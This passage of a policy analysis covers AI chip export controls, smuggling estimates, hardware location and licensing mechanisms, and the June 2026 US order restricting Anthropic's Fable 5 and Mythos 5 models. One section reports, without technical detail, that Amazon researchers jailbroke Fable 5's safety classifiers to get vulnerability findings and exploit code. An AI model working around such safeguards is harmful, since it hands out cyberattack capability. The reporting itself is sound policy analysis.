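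The government can punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter licensing. It can also put companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. It is hard to predict how much the government will use these powers. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary had complained the week before that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up"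 with Beijing. Export controls are also used as leverage in trade talks, and officials may enforce them less strictly when the talks are going well.

### Checking customers and cutting them off

A rule on rental depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are, much as banks must under "know your customer" rules. A provider would identify each large customer and its ultimate owner, add up the computing power the customer uses across linked sites, and ask whether the customer is renting it on to somebody else. Before the total passed the limit, the provider would apply for a licence or turn the business away. The November rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate direct and indirect ownership in this way.

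ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs customer checks on rented compute to enforce even its existing policies, and to learn how others get around them. The checks would give officials a record of who uses how much compute, which they can't get from shipping documents. The weakness is that providers would have to investigate their own paying customers. They could easily miss small accounts with obscure owners, but it would be harder to overlook rentals of thousands of chips for months, which matter most for frontier training.

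The rule's legal basis is weaker than it looks. The rule regulates the supply and use of chips abroad but does not declare that renting out computing power is an export, so it probably doesn't cover chips that have never left the United States. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, says the bill passed by the House would give the bureau clear authority over remote access, but warns that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Morrison Foerster adds that the November rule's claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal are contestable, so operators may well fight it.

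If the checks do work, rental is easier to control than sale. The provider keeps the chips and can close an account within minutes if a customer turns out to be lying or the government changes its policy. Nobody can do that with an H200 already in a Chinese data centre, unless it has built-in remote control. A government that expects to change its policy therefore has good reason to prefer supervised rental to sales. However, cutting off access only stops further computation, so a customer keeps any model it has already downloaded.

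### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is close to this, at 466,000 chips. Because many were newer models, they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

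Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which cover about 157,000 allegedly diverted chips. The researchers discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Their central guess is that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, based partly on similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

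The other method starts with sellers inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the estimated number of chips each sold, then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own supply. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The second route borrows from CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, whose researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS warns that these data are probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares all three:

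| Estimate of chips smuggled into China | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |

Both later estimates draw on the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap of over $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

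Two alleged schemes account for over four-fifths of the documented chips. In the first, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. They specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived. The second involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips imported there have been re-exported.

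This concentration helps enforcement, because breaking up one large ring can stop more chips than catching hundreds of small dealers. Feldgoise calls this the realistic goal and considers complete prevention impossible. However, large rings may dominate the records partly because they are easier to notice. Local law can also hinder enforcement, since reselling controlled chips is legal inside China and, as Tang notes, Malaysian law permits some re-exports. Members of Congress want chips to report their location, which would give investigators more leads.

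Tighter rules also increase the reward for smuggling. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was off the market.

### Total compute and the best model

The controls have left China with much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. China's own production is far from closing the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei's total output of computing power will be about 1/25 of Nvidia's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each one is slower.

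In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest AI data centres in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger could supply its AI equipment with up to 286 megawatts, yet its computing capacity is only about 7% of that of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity but is short of good chips, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

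The comparison covers only one data centre in each country, which is too few to represent either. Horinger also runs on Huawei's own chips, so the comparison leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented. It is better evidence of what China can build without American technology than of which chips its best developers can use.

The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the leading Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. In the newsletter *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. These figures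 measure different things, and outsiders can't compare American companies' unreleased models, but all three estimates suggest a lag of well under a year.

That is surprisingly short given the gap in compute. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute has about as much as the leader had nearly two years earlier. Chinese developers have evidently made up most of the difference in other ways.

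One explanation is that a single training run needs only a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a run on 100,000 H100s would use 5% of them. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, improve their methods, learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models. Smuggling probably adds more to China's total supply of chips than to the number available for training any one model, since many of the known orders were for a few hundred chips and went to scattered buyers.

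A country's total compute matters less for how good its best model is than for how many experiments its researchers can try, how many customers its companies can serve and how many AI agents can work at once. But if AI agents come to do most AI research, a country with far fewer chips could also fall further behind on the best model.

It is harder to say how much of the compute gap is due to the controls. Nvidia would surely have sold more to China without them, and smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get enough legally. But China's own restrictions on the H20 also reduced the country's supply of chips, and American companies would have spent enormous sums on data centres even without the controls. I think there is strong evidence that the controls have reduced China's total compute, but only weak evidence that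 they have held back its best models by more than a few months.

### Whether the controls are worth their cost

Supporters of the controls consider the compute gap a success worth protecting. McGuire argues that the United States should keep its controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. On this view, selling H200s to China gives away an advantage that it could not soon match by itself. Somala and Bye accept that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030, but find that the controls limit its most important ways of scaling up.

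Critics start with the costs to American companies. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* expresses the most concern about firms that make chipmaking equipment, one of the few parts of the industry in which the United States still does advanced manufacturing. It cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the domestic firms that make the controlled technologies. Lost sales can also reduce funding for research, which would eventually weaken the lead that the controls are meant to preserve.

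Chip controls also strain relations with other countries. The AI Diffusion framework angered allies before it took effect, and the November rule singles out five countries that the United States needs for enforcement. Senate bills would go further and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Malaysia has said it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, but it also wants investment in data centres.

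The most serious objection is that the controls speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies that can't rely on American chips have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders pay for its next generation of chips. Supporters can reply that China adopted a policy of becoming a world leader in every part of the semiconductor supply chain in 2014, years before the controls on AI chips, and that it restricted the H20 when the United States was willing to sell it. Beijing clearly wants its own industry with or without the controls. The controls may still have made private companies keener to help build it, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

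The value of the lead also depends on which danger the controls are meant to reduce. A large advantage in total compute helps a government compete for military or economic power. It does much less to prevent misuse, because several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and anyone can download one a few months after American companies release something comparable.

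## Building checks into the chips

An export licence controls the sale of a chip but gives officials little idea where it goes afterwards. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Each tracker covers one shipment, and only until someone finds it. Some researchers and members of Congress would rather have the chip report where it is, and a few proposals would also let the chip limit what its owner can do with it.

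Researchers call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. They sit in a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that operates it) and report or limit where or how people use the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four main kinds and notes that a mechanism may need only a software update if the chip already has security features it can use. The table orders the four by how much control they give. Its assessments of readiness come mostly from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them.

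| Mechanism | What it does | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows roughly where a chip is | Firmware and a network of servers | Near-term |
| Workload verification | Proves what a chip is running | Existing security features for simple reports, new hardware for stronger proof | Commercial versions near-term; versions fit for a treaty need research |
| Cluster limits | Cap how many chips can work together at high speed | Outside network equipment, or chips and network cards with built-in limits | Outside limits near-term; built-in limits need research |
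| Offline licensing | Slows or stops a chip when its licence runs out | Probably new chips with strong protection against tampering | Needs research |

### Measuring distance with a signal

The most developed mechanism is delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and uses the time the exchange took to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

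Suppose the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and back, so the one-way trip took 5 milliseconds at most. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, at roughly 200 km per millisecond, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre.

The result is an upper bound on the chip's distance because computing the signature, usually indirect cable routes and network equipment all add time. A chip 200 km away might easily take 10 milliseconds to answer. Its owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. For enforcement, 1,500 km is the safer figure, since a radio link carries signals at almost the full speed of light and could be faster than fibre.

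An upper bound on a chip's distance from a server is enough for export controls if the server is in the right place. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The check is harder from Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, because a chip would have to respond in under a millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border. Extra servers narrow the area where the chip could be, because it has to be within range of all of them.

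If an owner delayed every answer from a chip, the range of possible locations would be very wide, perhaps the whole globe. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat such a wide range as a warning sign. A poor internet connection could have a similar effect, so they would have to expect some false alarms.

Satellite positioning is much more precise, but GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner can fake them. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for delay-based checks, the think tank IAPS accepts their lower precision because they are harder to fool.

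The system also looks cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost under a million dollars and take as little as six months. The system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, one alleged smuggling scheme involved $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. These estimates cover the equipment, but the government would still need investigators to follow up on what the system found.

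Transformer reports that engineers successfully demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google as landmarks, so a full system might not need purpose-built ones. The demonstration is good evidence that the method can work on chips already in use. It doesn't show how accurate the method would be across thousands of data centres, some of them run by people trying to deceive the system, because the owners in the demonstration were cooperative.

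### Whether a location check is a back door

Critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials a hidden way into encrypted communications. Chinese authorities have also questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors or "kill switches" and argued that both are bad ideas.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for the delay-based method. The Clipper Chip would have let officials read people's messages, whereas the landmark server only sends the chip a random number and times its reply. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a technology policy research group, told AI Frontiers that the check reveals nothing about the owner's data or what the chip is doing, and doesn't give the chip's exact position. The method also doesn't require a way to switch the chip off.

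Privacy is still a concern. A government that combined location results with a register of owners would know roughly where a large part of the world's AI computing power was and who held it. Foreign customers would also have to trust that the new firmware did only what Nvidia claimed. Outside experts could inspect the code, but that may not reassure a customer who thinks the US government can pressure Nvidia.

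### Proving which chip answered

The timing is useful only if the server knows which chip replied. A smuggler could move a chip to China and leave behind a decoy that answers in its place. The chip's secret key prevents this as long as nobody else has a copy. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove.

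Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident because Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and specialised laboratory equipment might recover the key. They propose identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a number.

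In their test, many parts of the chip race to read and increase the same counter, and the program records the order in which they succeed. That order differs slightly from one chip to another. The server supplies a random starting number that changes how the race runs, so an owner can't resend an old result. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many starting numbers before selling it, and the server would later compare new results with those records.

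Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s. They ran the test ten times on every chip with each of two starting numbers, which gave 480 results. A single new result matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and kept the closer match, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

This is a promising result from a very small sample. Smugglers alone moved several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and two chips are more likely to have similar fingerprints in a group that size than among 24. Tee and Happel also say researchers still need to check whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether someone could simulate a chip well enough to fake its answer.

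The test's running time could be an even bigger problem. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, 290 times as long as the 10-millisecond exchange described above. If the running time varied by just 1%, or an owner found a way to make the test 1% faster, the difference would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel more than 4,300 km and back. The fingerprint would therefore have to be much quicker, or take almost exactly the same time on every run, before it could replace the key in a distance check.

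Other work suggests that the differences between chips are real, but the samples are even smaller. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports that a program could always tell two chips of the same model apart by how quickly they accessed their memory caches. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a similar fingerprint stayed stable under heavy load on two newer chips, though the two were different products. A simpler approach uses tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), these reveal a chip's model but can't distinguish it from others of that model, so they would not expose a decoy of the same type.

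### What a location check is worth

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares physical inspections, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several ways to locate a chip electronically, based on whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

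The researchers then simulated the cost of both methods in more than 10 million scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. However, the scenarios combine assumptions about costs and smuggling, and nobody has yet run either system at scale. The researchers still want inspections as a supplement, because inspectors could seize a chip that a ping shows is in the wrong place.

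CSET concludes that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

A smuggler can evade location tracking by disconnecting a chip from the internet. Officials could investigate chips that stop reporting, but chips also stop reporting when they break down, sit in storage or run in a secure facility. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The location would be the same in both cases, so officials would need customer checks at the data centre to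 tell them apart.

CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security let companies choose their own method at first. The bureau could mandate particular methods after a testing period. A single body would track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and report any found elsewhere. This body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Whichever body does the reporting, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by the bureau run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

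### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The act covers the advanced AI chips and computers on the US export control list, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Ping-based checks are one way to comply. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also accepts periodic inspections at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would decide which methods are acceptable.

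The committee's version gives the government much more time than the original bill did:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report possible diversion or tampering | Rule due 180 days after enactment | Rule due 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
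| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If these deadlines became law in December 2026, exported chips would need a mechanism by December 2027, but the stronger mechanisms could wait until the end of 2030. Rehman, a blogger who supports a pause and has no legal training, thinks this is far too slow. Rehman also objects to "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can return any moved chips before they arrive. That objection seems right, and Commerce could address it by making some visits unannounced.

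In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

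A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that some of the language comes from the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so some form of chip tracking will probably become law soon. The final deadlines may differ from the committee's.

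The chip industry opposed the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately told him it could do what the bill asks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. However, in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in.

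A more serious worry for Nvidia is that foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can track. Transformer describes the fear that tracking would drive them to Huawei. This threat is limited for now because Huawei is so far behind Nvidia. Tracking could even help some sales. A Malaysian company that could prove its chips were still in Malaysia would have a better case for buying more under the November rule. But buyers would gain very little if the government imposed tracking without easing other restrictions in return.

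Chips sold before the law takes effect are another gap. Nvidia could send their owners a firmware update, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it. The committee's version also covers later resales abroad, so it would apply to some older chips if their sellers obeyed the law. New sales will reduce the problem fairly quickly. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, these older chips would make up a third of that stock after one year and a ninth after two.

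That helps export controls more than it would help a pause, because the older chips will still exist after newer ones outnumber them, and a small share of the older chips is enough for a frontier training run.

### Proving what a chip is running

An official who knows where a chip is still can't tell whether it is training a prohibited model or recommending films. Some AI chips can already provide limited evidence of what they are running. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data hidden even from the owner of the machine. When the chip loads a program there, it computes a short number that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs that number with its secret key. Through this process, called remote attestation, an outsider who has the number for an approved program can confirm that the chip loaded that program.

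O'Gara and colleagues would extend the idea so that a developer could prove how much compute a training run used, or what data went into it, without revealing trade secrets. Regulators could then independently check the compute figures that developers report. Auditors could also test a model without access to its weights.

Commercial attestation mainly protects cloud customers who don't want their provider to see their data. A government trying to cheat on an agreement would be a much more capable adversary, with its own laboratories and full control of the building that houses the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore treats attestation for governance as a separate task that still needs research. It puts on-chip FLOP counting in the same category, although it would be useful for every compute threshold. A verifier would also have to combine reports from thousands of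 chips and make sure none was missing.

Outside measurements could provide a cross-check that doesn't rely on the chip's own reports. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recordings of an H200's power use during training, inference and ordinary computing, including some made to imitate an attempt at deception.

### Limiting how many chips can be linked

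A report on a training run may arrive too late to stop it. Limiting the links between chips would make the run itself harder, because frontier training requires thousands of chips to exchange data at very high speed.

One approach is to encrypt the traffic between chips and give each chip keys only for its approved partners. A chip outside the group could not communicate with the others, even if it were cabled to them. O'Gara and colleagues add that the same encryption would help protect model weights from theft, which gives companies their own reason to want it.

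A built-in limit on how many chips can be linked could enforce a rule like the one Scher and colleagues propose, under which clusters of more than sixteen H100s would need monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just enough to run the largest open-weight models, which take up about one terabyte. A larger model might not fit. Any such limit has this side effect, which gets worse as models grow.

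Governments could start with limits in the network equipment outside the chips, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers possible in the near term. But someone who controls the building could replace that equipment more easily than they could alter a chip. Limits built into the chips would be stronger, but designers would have to make them work with many kinds of chip and network. Neither kind of limit would stop a developer who managed to train across many small clusters with slow links between them.

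### Licences that run out

Offline licensing gives the most control. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a chip that slows down sharply or stops once it has used up a fixed budget of FLOP. To continue, the owner needs a new licence, which is a signed code from an authority. The chip does not need an internet connection, since the owner can bring the code to it by other means.

An H100 running at 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so a budget of that size would last a month. If the authority stopped issuing licences, every H100 in constant use would use up its budget within that month. This would include smuggled chips, even if nobody had found them, which is a major advantage over location checks, which only help officials work out where to look.

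A budget for each chip does not limit the size of a training run, though. Ten thousand H100s with a month's budget each could together perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 ceiling Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The authority would have to know which chips were working together, or combine licences with a cluster limit.

The objection to remote shutdown is strong here, because withholding a licence affects the owner in the same way as sending the chip a signal to stop. A technical failure at the authority could halt chips that hospitals or banks depend on, and someone who stole its signing key could issue unlimited licences. Shorter licences allow a faster halt but make these failures more damaging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could always allow a basic set of safe tasks, even without a licence. That would reduce the harm considerably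 if the chip could identify which tasks were safe.

The same paper considers who should sign the licences. If any one of several governments can sign, no government can cut off another country's chips, but a single lenient government can keep every chip running. If all of them have to sign, any one of them can shut down the others' chips. A majority rule falls between the two, though the majority could still cut off a country in the minority. China seems unlikely to accept licences that only the US government could sign, and the US would probably reject licences that only China could sign.

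None of this is close to deployment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists hardware-enforced licences, remote disablement and built-in off-switches among the mechanisms that need more research, and Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Licensing also needs much stronger protection against tampering than a location check does. A location system that misses some smuggled chips still produces useful leads, but a way around the licence could unlock large numbers of chips at once. O'Gara and colleagues treat licensing as an option to use if the risks come to justify it, and they want the research to start early because chips take so long to redesign.

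## Controlling access to models and training data

Even a chip that stopped working without a monthly licence would not prevent its owner from using someone else's model over the internet. A person in Shanghai with an ordinary laptop can query a model running in Virginia. Capabilities can spread by four routes that involve no sale of chips, and each needs its own control.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Main control | Can the developer undo it? |
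|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a paid service | Answers | Customer screening and staged release | It can close the account |
| Distillation | Answers to train another model on | Limits on bulk querying | It can stop further queries, but can't recover the answers |
| Theft of weights | A full copy of the model | Security | No |
| Open release | A full copy for anyone who wants one | Rules on what developers may release | No |

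### Staged release and customer screening

Developers usually sell access through a website or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can decide who uses the model and what it will do for them.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026 and controlled access to them differently. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. It put Fable 5 on general sale with much stronger safeguards.

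The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Some users try to trick the safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so a narrow jailbreak often gets the user nothing dangerous. This also obstructs legitimate users, such as programmers whose debugging looks like hacking. Even so, Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

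Until June the US government had mostly left these decisions to the companies. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that developers could choose whether to take part, but ten days after the order was signed the government used compulsion.

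### The order of 12 June 2026

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive told officials about this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

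On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

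On 26 June a second letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

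By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked routine coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. On 26 June another AI developer also released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown reports that the developer did this at the government's request and told officials who the partners were.

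Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the details of the technique could repeat the test.

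The two sides in the dispute applied different tests for when a government should restrict a model, which Hoefer (2026) distinguishes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic relied on the incremental test and warned that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if applied to every company.

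The incremental test avoids pointless restrictions, but officials need up-to-date knowledge of every rival model to apply it. If two companies reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, each can also cite the other's model as a reason not to restrict its own, and the government can restrict neither. Hoefer defends the capability test by arguing that nobody can take a capability back after it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

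### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. It has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previously known letter had covered every foreigner.

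The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section 744.22 odd because the order also applied to people from countries that the section does not mention.

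A bigger difficulty is that using a model may not count as receiving an export at all. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But a Fable 5 user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or source code. As with rented chips, the export bureau's past opinions had treated remote use as outside its rules, and the House had passed its remote-access bill because existing law did not seem to cover such access.

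Commerce could argue that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, and that access therefore amounts to release. The Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That would support blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for withdrawing a whole model.

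No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. The government could therefore send a similar letter again, and the company that received it would face the same uncertainty.

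### The trouble with control by nationality

A developer typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Even a passport would not have been enough to determine who was allowed access in June, because the order exempted foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. Anthropic would have needed immigration records for a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

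Access is even harder to control when the customer is a business. A company may build the model into its own software, letting foreign employees and contractors use it without opening an account. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies might have to control every internal tool and automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model.

Nationality is also a poor guide to risk. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian programmer. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The second letter worked better because Commerce approved organisations, along with any foreigners they employed. A developer can investigate a few hundred organisations in some depth, so this approach is practical for a model like Mythos 5 but not for a mass-market product.

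The shutdown also alarmed other countries. IAPP quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Foreign governments now have another reason to build their own models or use open-weight ones, over which the US government has much less control.

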